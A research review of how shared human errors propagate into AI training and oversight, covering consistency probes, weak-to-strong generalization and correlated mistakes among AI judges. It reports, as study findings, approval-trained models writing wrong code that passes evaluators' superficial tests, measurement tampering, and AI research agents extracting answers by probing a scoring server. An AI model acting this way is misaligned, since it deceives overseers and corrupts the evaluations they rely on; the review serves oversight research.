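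CCS turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's internal activity for each. It subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the difference in wording matters less. A linear probe then converts the activity into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" statement is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" statement is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

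[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the probabilities add up to one. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 50% for everything. With it, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a loss of 0.25, while 90% and 10% give 0.01.

The formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true", because reversing every answer gives the same loss. The calculation of three judges' accuracy from their agreements had the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to identify the "true" end without labels, but in their tests they used whichever direction matched the answer key better.

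On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the models, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were not misled. The questions were ones people can judge well, such as whether a film review was positive, so the experiment did not test CCS on errors that people share.

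### Features that behave like truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS formula cannot single out truth. Take any property that gives each question a value h of 1 or 0, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

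The property "most people would answer yes" therefore satisfies the formula just as well as the property "the answer is yes". A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the formula, shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. Both depend on which features are most prominent in the model's activity.

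In experiments, probes learned prominent features instead of truth. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, learned to detect the added word perfectly, and average accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

A more realistic prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose opinion everybody copied, then assigned her a random opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third test, the prompt showed Alice answering questions correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new questions about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, even though the prompt had not stated her opinion on those questions. Two other unsupervised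 methods mostly gave the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues infer that better consistency tests could have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different groups believe, and each group's beliefs may be consistent. But their experiments don't show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film-review test, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the final word matched the word Alice used.

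*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by reducing the influence of distracting features. This assumes that the features being reduced do not include the one of interest, and there is no general way to check that without labels.

### Letting a model label its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. (Jiaxin Wen also led the disputed study of models learning to mislead people.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that a model can predict from each other. The score of a set is

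α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the importance of predictability. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same question as correct. Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method improves one set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
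2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the rest.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models trained on other labels and that of the best CCS probe.

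| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67% |
| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53% |
| Predicting a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) | not reported |

ICM's advantage over human labels on chatbot replies is weak evidence about shared errors. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four people, so ICM may only have removed the quirks of individual annotators.

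The gender test is more informative because the correct answers came from the bloggers themselves. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the model's labels were much more accurate than theirs. But the accuracy figures don't show how many mistakes the annotators shared.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, without human labels. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained with human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a separate reward model, so they don't show whether either assistant avoided mistakes that people approve of.

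ICM fails when the concept its users want is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to sort poems this way, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A shared misconception could cause the opposite problem, because it may be more salient than the truth. Suppose a model, given the other labels in a set, assigns 90% probability to each of 100 correct labels and 95% to each of 100 labels based on a popular misconception. The log probabilities add up to −10.5 for the correct set and −5.1 for the mistaken one. If neither set contains a contradiction, ICM scores the mistaken set higher.

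*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work. What the pretrained model has learned about which answers belong together helps to the extent that it approximates the process that generated the data. The model learned most of this from human writing, so a method that uses no human labels still depends on what people have written.

### When another feature is more salient

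Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of these methods on harder data. In place of ICM, they used a similar method that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared this method with ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, and Canavan and colleagues report that the two methods produce similarly accurate labels.

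The first test added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, probably because these features were less salient to the model.

In another test, the methods had to label political statements as true or false. Although the prompt asked about accuracy, almost all of the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only certain combinations of many probes avoided this. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth, but they did not test a widely held misconception. Most of these experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

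Unsupervised methods also had trouble with rare errors. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, none had more than a 75% chance of ranking a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on easy, correctly labelled examples reached 87% with a larger model. This matters for shared errors because a company's approved answers may be mostly correct, with only a few mistakes that every reviewer missed.

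Combining several probes or adding easy labelled examples helped in some tests, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure may go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods when they have no answer key to check the results against.

### Misconceptions as coherent as the truth

A direct test would give a model a falsehood as internally consistent as the truth and see which one it prefers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, came close with small models trained from scratch. Each mathematics problem in the training text appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to the solutions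 being compared. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions a 59.0% share, while smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors followed consistent false rules, the share was 43.5–48.8% across all model sizes, below half mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Training a large enough model therefore resembled averaging over a panel of judges, in that it could partly filter out scattered mistakes but not a systematic one.

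One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem and left the remaining steps correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Real misconceptions may also be easier to reject than most of the false rules, because other texts can contain evidence against them. For example, a model trained on the schoolbook account of lift has probably also been trained on texts about aeroplanes flying upside down. But the truth and the falsehood were equally common in Krestnikov's training text, whereas a real misconception may be far more common than its correction.

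Large models can apparently distinguish past misconceptions from the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined falsehoods that people once believed. The direction in a model's activity that separated these from other falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the direction for truth. But the models had learned from texts written after people corrected the errors, and the truth probe may have been measuring how plausible a statement sounded.

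The same reservation applies to ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA, the strongest result so far on real misconceptions. The model's most coherent labels mostly contradicted those misconceptions, but its training data probably included the corrections. Simpler consistency checks seem to do worse on these questions. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation on TruthfulQA between answering reworded questions consistently and answering them correctly.

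Consistency methods have exposed mistakes in strong models and recovered corrections to some common misconceptions. None of these experiments tested a large model on an error that its training texts repeated without correction. Researchers could run such a test by training a model only on texts written before a discovery overturned a belief everyone held, then checking whether the model's most coherent answers match the discovery or the old belief.

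## Experiments on models trained by mistaken supervisors

Training a model on the judgments of mistaken reviewers does not always teach it their mistakes. If the model has already learned the correct explanation of lift from physics texts, for example, the training may bring out that knowledge instead. Researchers have tested this by training capable models with a supervisor known to be wrong on some questions.

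### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, a small model stands in for the human reviewers. Researchers train it on correct answers, have it label new questions, and then train a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

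gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one test on photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student trained on its labels 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels. The student trained on the supervisor's labels recovered 7.6 points, or 41.5% of the gap.

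The team ran the experiments at OpenAI, mostly on language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Most students recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to ordinary training on human feedback.

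Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the student's own prediction is better than the supervisor's label. If the student had read only the mistaken schoolbook account of lift, the method would make it more confident in that account.

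### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 30% of questions. If the errors are random, a student can't predict which labels are wrong, so it matches the most labels (70%) by answering correctly. But if the supervisor mislabels exactly the longest 30%, a student can match every label by learning to reverse its answers to long questions, so training favours copying the mistake.

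Burns and colleagues compared the effects of systematic and random errors on a set of science questions. The student was a linear probe that used all of a model's internal features, and the supervisors were probes that used only some of them, so the student could reproduce any mistake they made. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with equally inaccurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as averaging the ratings of a panel of judges does.

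Ordinary training of language models gave similar results. Students copied errors on the longest questions much sooner than they copied the natural mistakes of a small model. In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question, so the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the reward for confidence, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it.

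Human misconceptions may be closer to this extreme than a small model's mistakes are. A language model has read a vast amount of human writing and can probably predict easily what people would say about lift. Burns and colleagues list this as one of two main reasons their results may be too optimistic. The other is that the students had read human-written text demonstrating the abilities the experiments were trying to bring out. The photograph test avoided the second problem because its students had learned from unlabeled images, and they still recovered part of the gap.

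Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. A LessWrong post, *weak to strong generalization*, argues that this cannot continue indefinitely, because a strong enough student of a weak enough supervisor will eventually learn the supervisor's errors. Many students in the experiments improved at first and then got worse as they learned those errors. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. A company could use gold tasks for this if they included questions its reviewers get wrong.

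### Later work on biased supervisors

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze mathematically which of a supervisor's errors a student model inherits. They study students that learn linearly and can represent only certain patterns. In the simplest case, such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest. The supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the student's. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student of one group has an error of 3 and the student of the other an error of 6.

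Li and Cai also construct two worlds in which the supervisors give the same answers to every question but the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor has a squared error 1 point higher than that supervisor's in one world and 3 points lower in the other. Comparing the supervisors doesn't reveal the error they share, as is true of any panel of judges. Without correct labels, any rule for predicting whether training will help is wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

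A modest number of correct labels can be enough to determine which supervisors to trust. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, and a more complex student doesn't need more. If all the supervisors make exactly the same mistake, correct labels can reveal it, but changing how much weight each supervisor gets can't remove it.

More labels from the same supervisors don't help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for its own statistical model, that briefly training a student model on a weak supervisor's labels does not make it converge on the truth. The student starts with one bias and the labels add another, and combining the two does not generally remove the bias.

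*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) comes closer to planting a consistent error. It studies supervisors and data with a systematic bias, such as one a model might learn from photographs in which most waterbirds are on water. The paper retrains the student on only the examples where it is most confident, which produced consistent and substantial gains. However, such biases usually have exceptions in the data, such as a waterbird on land, and the student can learn from them. If every reviewer believes the mistaken schoolbook account of lift, no label contradicts it, and the student may be most confident about the examples labeled according to that account.

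### AI agents that improve the method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of questions about which chatbot reply is better, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

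The supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The labels contained the small model's own mistakes, with no consistent errors added on purpose. Some of the agents' methods would probably do badly on consistent errors. One of them, which recovered 75% of the gap, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels are easiest to predict from the student's internal activity and best match the labels of similar examples. A random mistake stands out from the labels of similar examples, so this method tends to discard it. But if reviewers mislabel every question about lift in the same way, each wrong label matches the labels of similar questions and looks reliable.

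Another method, which recovered 93%, gives more weight to labels that agree with a Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) probe of the student. This works as long as the probe tracks what is true, but if it tracks what most people believe, the method gives more weight to labels that contain the reviewers' shared mistakes.

The agents could also send predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the correct answers and returned the share of the gap recovered. Some agents extracted answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. A company with mistaken reviewers would lack a server that scores predictions against correct answers. If the server had used the reviewers' verdicts instead, the agents would have been searching for methods that reproduce the reviewers' mistakes.

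When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to get the model to express its preferences, because they asked it only for a one-word choice between two replies.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used similar agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For all ten, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because fixes for them can be tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person, so their success is little evidence about supervisors who are wrong.

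### Training on easy questions

A company can avoid its reviewers' mistakes by training only on questions whose answers it can check, but it then has to hope that the model's accuracy carries over to harder questions. Burns and colleagues tried this with correct labels on chess puzzles. Training on easy puzzles made models better on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

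In the 2026 experiment with AI agents, the best method also worked in mathematics and programming, where some test problems were harder than those in the training data. But success on the harder problems did not show that a method drew on the student's knowledge. The agents found that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and methods that exploited patterns like this also succeeded on the harder problems.

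Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to very different material. Although the probe was trained only on correct labels, it followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, as most of the unsupervised methods did. It ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones with 87% success on a model with 70 billion parameters and 67% on one with 8 billion.

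They also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A well-behaved method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. No method trained on easy questions or without labels reached 60% on a scale where 50% means equal confidence in both and 100% means confidence only in the mathematics. A developer therefore could not have used the scores to identify questions the method could not judge.

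Another difficulty is deciding which questions are easy. The easy questions in these experiments had correct labels because the researchers had an answer key. A company might instead treat a question as easy when all its reviewers agree quickly, and the question about wings would then qualify. To keep shared errors out of the training set, the company has to choose questions that a measurement or a proof has settled.

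### Training on human approval

A model can also learn which mistakes its reviewers fail to notice. To study this, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on a reading task and a programming task. For reading, 35 freelancers saw a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Each model answered 250 questions per task, and evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

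The researchers trained two reading models, each with a different reward model. One reward model was based on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on general chatbot preferences. The first column shows how often evaluators reached the wrong verdict, and the second shows how often they approved a wrong answer.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
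|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found faults in the training for the reading task, so the programming results deserve more weight. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the higher approval.

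The programming experiment also shows how a blind spot shared by evaluators can shape what a model learns. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

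The evaluators' verdicts correlated more with each other (0.63) than with the correct answer (0.49). If their mistakes had been independent given the correct answer, the correlation between two evaluators would have been 0.49², or 0.24. The rest must come from programs that tend to mislead several evaluators at once, or whose faults several evaluators tend to notice.

These are still not shared errors in the strict sense, because the benchmark's tests caught them. People had designed those tests without a time limit, and there were 34 per problem on average. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human approval, so the experiment shows what could happen if reviewers always tested programs in the same superficial way. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often, which supports the idea that the flawed reward was responsible.

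### Reading the truth from a model that gives false answers

If a model contains information that its approved answer is wrong, that information might be detectable in its internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models that answer correctly when a prompt names Alice and follow a false rule when it names Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78. The researchers made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions.

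The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, with correct labels, and then applied them to Bob's. They measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the probes learned only from Alice's easiest questions and judged Bob's hardest ones. The best type recovered 75% of the gap, which ran from 53% to 87%, so it ranked a true statement first roughly 78% of the time, although the model was giving Bob's false answers.

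The lower end of that gap is the score of a probe trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels, so it shows what happens when a probe's own labels are wrong. This probe scored 53%, hardly better than guessing. On subtraction it scored 37%, meaning that it usually picked the false statement. A probe trained on correct labels for the same prompts scored about 86%, so the truth was present in the model's activity and the wrong labels made the first probe miss it.

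Training without labels did not solve the problem either. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the prompts together, it recovered only 15% of the gap in the hard test, and another unsupervised method recovered 36%. A detector that learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions did better at a simpler task, ranking one of Bob's hard questions as more suspicious than one of Alice's 95% of the time. A developer could use it to find questions to check, but it would not supply the right answers.

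Quirky models are a favourable test in one respect, because their training included the correct answers under Alice's name. A model that learned a misconception everyone shares would not have been trained on the correct answers. Planted mistakes may also be easier to detect than those that arise naturally. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had identified the faulty programs of a deliberately sabotaged model with a score of 99.3%. It did little better than chance on their own approval-trained model. They conclude that success on planted deception may not carry over. Another possibility is that their model, with only 7 billion parameters, had no internal representation of its programs being wrong for a probe to find.

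### When measurements and outcomes come apart

In 2023, Roger and colleagues published a related benchmark on measurement tampering, where a model makes the measurements look right without bringing about the result they should indicate. An example is the vault whose camera shows a diamond that is no longer there. As Mallen and colleagues describe the benchmark, its models learned to predict several measurements that stand in for an outcome. Probes and other methods, trained only on examples where the measurements were accurate, then had to predict the outcome itself.

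Unlike the quirky models, these were not trained directly on the true answers. Mallen and colleagues think this makes them less like a capable AI system under supervision, but it may be more realistic for shared errors, since nobody can train a model on answers that nobody knows. The approach still requires someone to pick out examples in which the measurements can be trusted. If all the inspectors trust the same faulty gauge, the probe will learn from their examples to predict the gauge's readings.

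*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to decide which of a weak supervisor's labels to keep, aiming to filter out wrong labels more reliably than the supervisor's stated confidence can. The filter has to learn what a correct label looks like from examples, and if those examples contain the supervisor's misconception, it will keep labels that repeat it. *MechELK* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features without needing labels. Wrong labels therefore cannot corrupt the features, but they could lead a developer to choose a feature that represents popular belief instead of truth. *MechELK*'s tests include quirky models and TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions that people have already corrected.

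Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose reviewers have unanimously approved 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a probe is right 80% of the time whether or not the reviewers are. It will reject 160 of the wrong answers and 1,960 of the right ones. A laboratory that tests only the rejected answers will find an error in about one in 13 tests, compared with one in 50 if it picks answers at random. If the probe has learned to reproduce the reviewers' verdicts perfectly, it will reject none of the 200 wrong answers.

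## Whether AI judges make different mistakes from people

An AI judge can help expose an error that every human reviewer shares only if it doesn't make the same error. Some overlap seems likely, because AI judges learn about the world mainly from texts that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings. If the texts and the raters both repeat the mistaken schoolbook explanation of how wings produce lift, the judge will probably accept it too. Yang and colleagues add that people and models can respond to the same irrelevant cues, such as an answer's length or the order in which answers appear.

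### Misconceptions learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tested language models for imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because people often write them. The large models of the time were much less truthful than people, and the paper predicted that making models larger would probably not solve the problem. Later models do far better on these questions. The Llama 3 models that Wen and colleagues trained without an answer key in 2025 recognised the true answers about 91% of the time.

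That score may overstate how well the models can tell true answers from misconceptions. People have already corrected these misconceptions, and the wording of the answers can reveal which ones are true. If most of the true answers are denials, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", a model can score well by favouring sentences that contain "not". *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues by adding myths that also contain negations.

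Human ratings can pass on misconceptions too. Developers could ask raters what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. *Position* (2026) describes this as a real but partial improvement, because raters' existing beliefs can still influence their answers.

### How similar AI judges are to each other

AI judges from different developers may not catch each other's mistakes, because language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models shared more wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same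 architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement. If the key is wrong about a question, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

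Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. In its simplest form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree in this sense on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also treats different wrong answers as disagreements and takes account of the probability that each model gives to each answer. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

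Similar models also judge each other leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjustment for the graded models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves because the judges approved wrong answers that they would also have given.

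Kohli's panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes, and using judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

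Kohli used a human majority vote as the answer key, so some of the errors the judges appeared to share could be cases where the human majority was wrong and every model was right. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on RewardBench, a test of AI judges with a different kind of answer key, so the correlation between judges doesn't depend on treating a human vote as correct.

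### Repeating the same confident errors

More recent models show the same pattern, including one called Jev that might be expected to make different mistakes because it works so differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied judges that check a piece of work against a list of criteria. Jev gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. The other judges were fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

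Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections of human ratings, 84 in total. The median verdict of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them. Individually, the language models gave Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. The median verdict also matched the wrong answer on 73 of 84 confident errors made by a second model of Jev's type.

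An "error" in this study is a departure from the human rating, and people often disagreed about the ratings. Where several people had rated each item, they were split on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. In a collection of learners' essays, Jev gave the lowest possible mark in all 12 of its confident errors, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. But ambiguity cannot explain every error. In a set of medical conversations, the physicians had agreed unanimously on 11 of the 12 items that Jev confidently got wrong, yet the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, where about 10 would be expected.

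These results show that when one AI judge disagrees with people, the others tend to disagree too. Their disagreement could reveal a human error, but because it is shared, three AI judges that contradict the reviewers are only slightly better evidence than one.

### People and AI on the same questions

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) is one of several studies that directly compare human and AI mistakes. It tested 13 image classifiers on small photographs of animals and vehicles and compared the results with three sets of human labels. All 13 classifiers were more accurate than the people (84.5–90.0% against 81.9–82.8%), even though they had learned from labels by the same kind of annotators, mistakes included.

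The classifiers made similar mistakes to each other but different ones from the people, even when Liu and colleagues trained them on different annotators' labels or gave them different architectures. Images that most classifiers got wrong were only slightly harder than average for people. But images that people labelled slowly or disagreed about were hard for the classifiers too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a similar finding from breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

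Neither finding shows what happens when reviewers share a misconception. Reviewers answer the question about wings quickly and all agree, so it would count as easy by these measures. If everyone misread a photograph, its reference label would probably also be wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using tasks closer to AI oversight, such as spotting deception, unsafe plans and factual errors. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with reference answers, and used the most common answer from three people as the human judgment on each item. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of the two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The following breakdown for Sonnet is derived from the published percentages.

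| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet and people were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Sonnet was much less accurate on the items that people got wrong (41%) than on those they got right (80%), but it could still have corrected many human mistakes.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about shared errors. Shi and colleagues selected datasets on which both people and models make mistakes, so each has more room to correct the other than on many ordinary tasks. A group of three can also give the wrong answer even though one member knows the right one, so Sonnet might do worse on questions that every person gets wrong.

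The overlap also depends on the task. People more often corrected the AI on deception, while the AI more often corrected people on questions about bias and fairness. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports almost no overlap between human and AI errors on one dataset, Hidden Agenda, but found relatively few cases overall in which people could correct the AI.

### Mixed crowds of people and models

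If people and models make partly different mistakes, a crowd containing both could do better than either alone. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested this in *Wisdom from Diversity* using news headlines, some genuine and some altered by swapping one social group for another. For example, a headline saying men were more likely than women to feel better off might be changed to say the reverse. The original headline was the right answer, so correctness didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

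Abels and Lenaerts compared 18 language models with people from an earlier experiment. They measured how much two judges' mistakes overlap on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the largest possible overlap). The overlap averaged 0.39 among people, 0.86 among models and 0.55 in mixed groups. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight, with models chosen for high scores on a general knowledge test.

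| Group | Simple average | Weights learned from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Mixing people and models helped in both columns, but most of the improvement came from learning which judges to trust on each type of headline, which requires gold tasks (tasks with known answers).

People in the study rated genuine headlines about good outcomes 17 points more believable, on a 100-point scale, when the headlines concerned White people than when they concerned African Americans. The models' average showed the same bias, at 24 points. A simple average over mixed groups of people and randomly chosen models still had a bias of 21 points, because the models shared the bias. In the mixed groups with high-scoring models, the learned weights reduced the bias to 4 points. The study used only one set of headlines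 and models that are now old, but it shows that the people and models in a mixed group can share a bias.

### Scattered and centralised error

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue against replacing human reviewers of scientific papers with AI. They acknowledge that human reviewing is inconsistent. In one experiment, other reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers that a conference accepted. But human errors partly cancel out because they are scattered across reviewers with different expertise. Models trained on similar data tend to share biases, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

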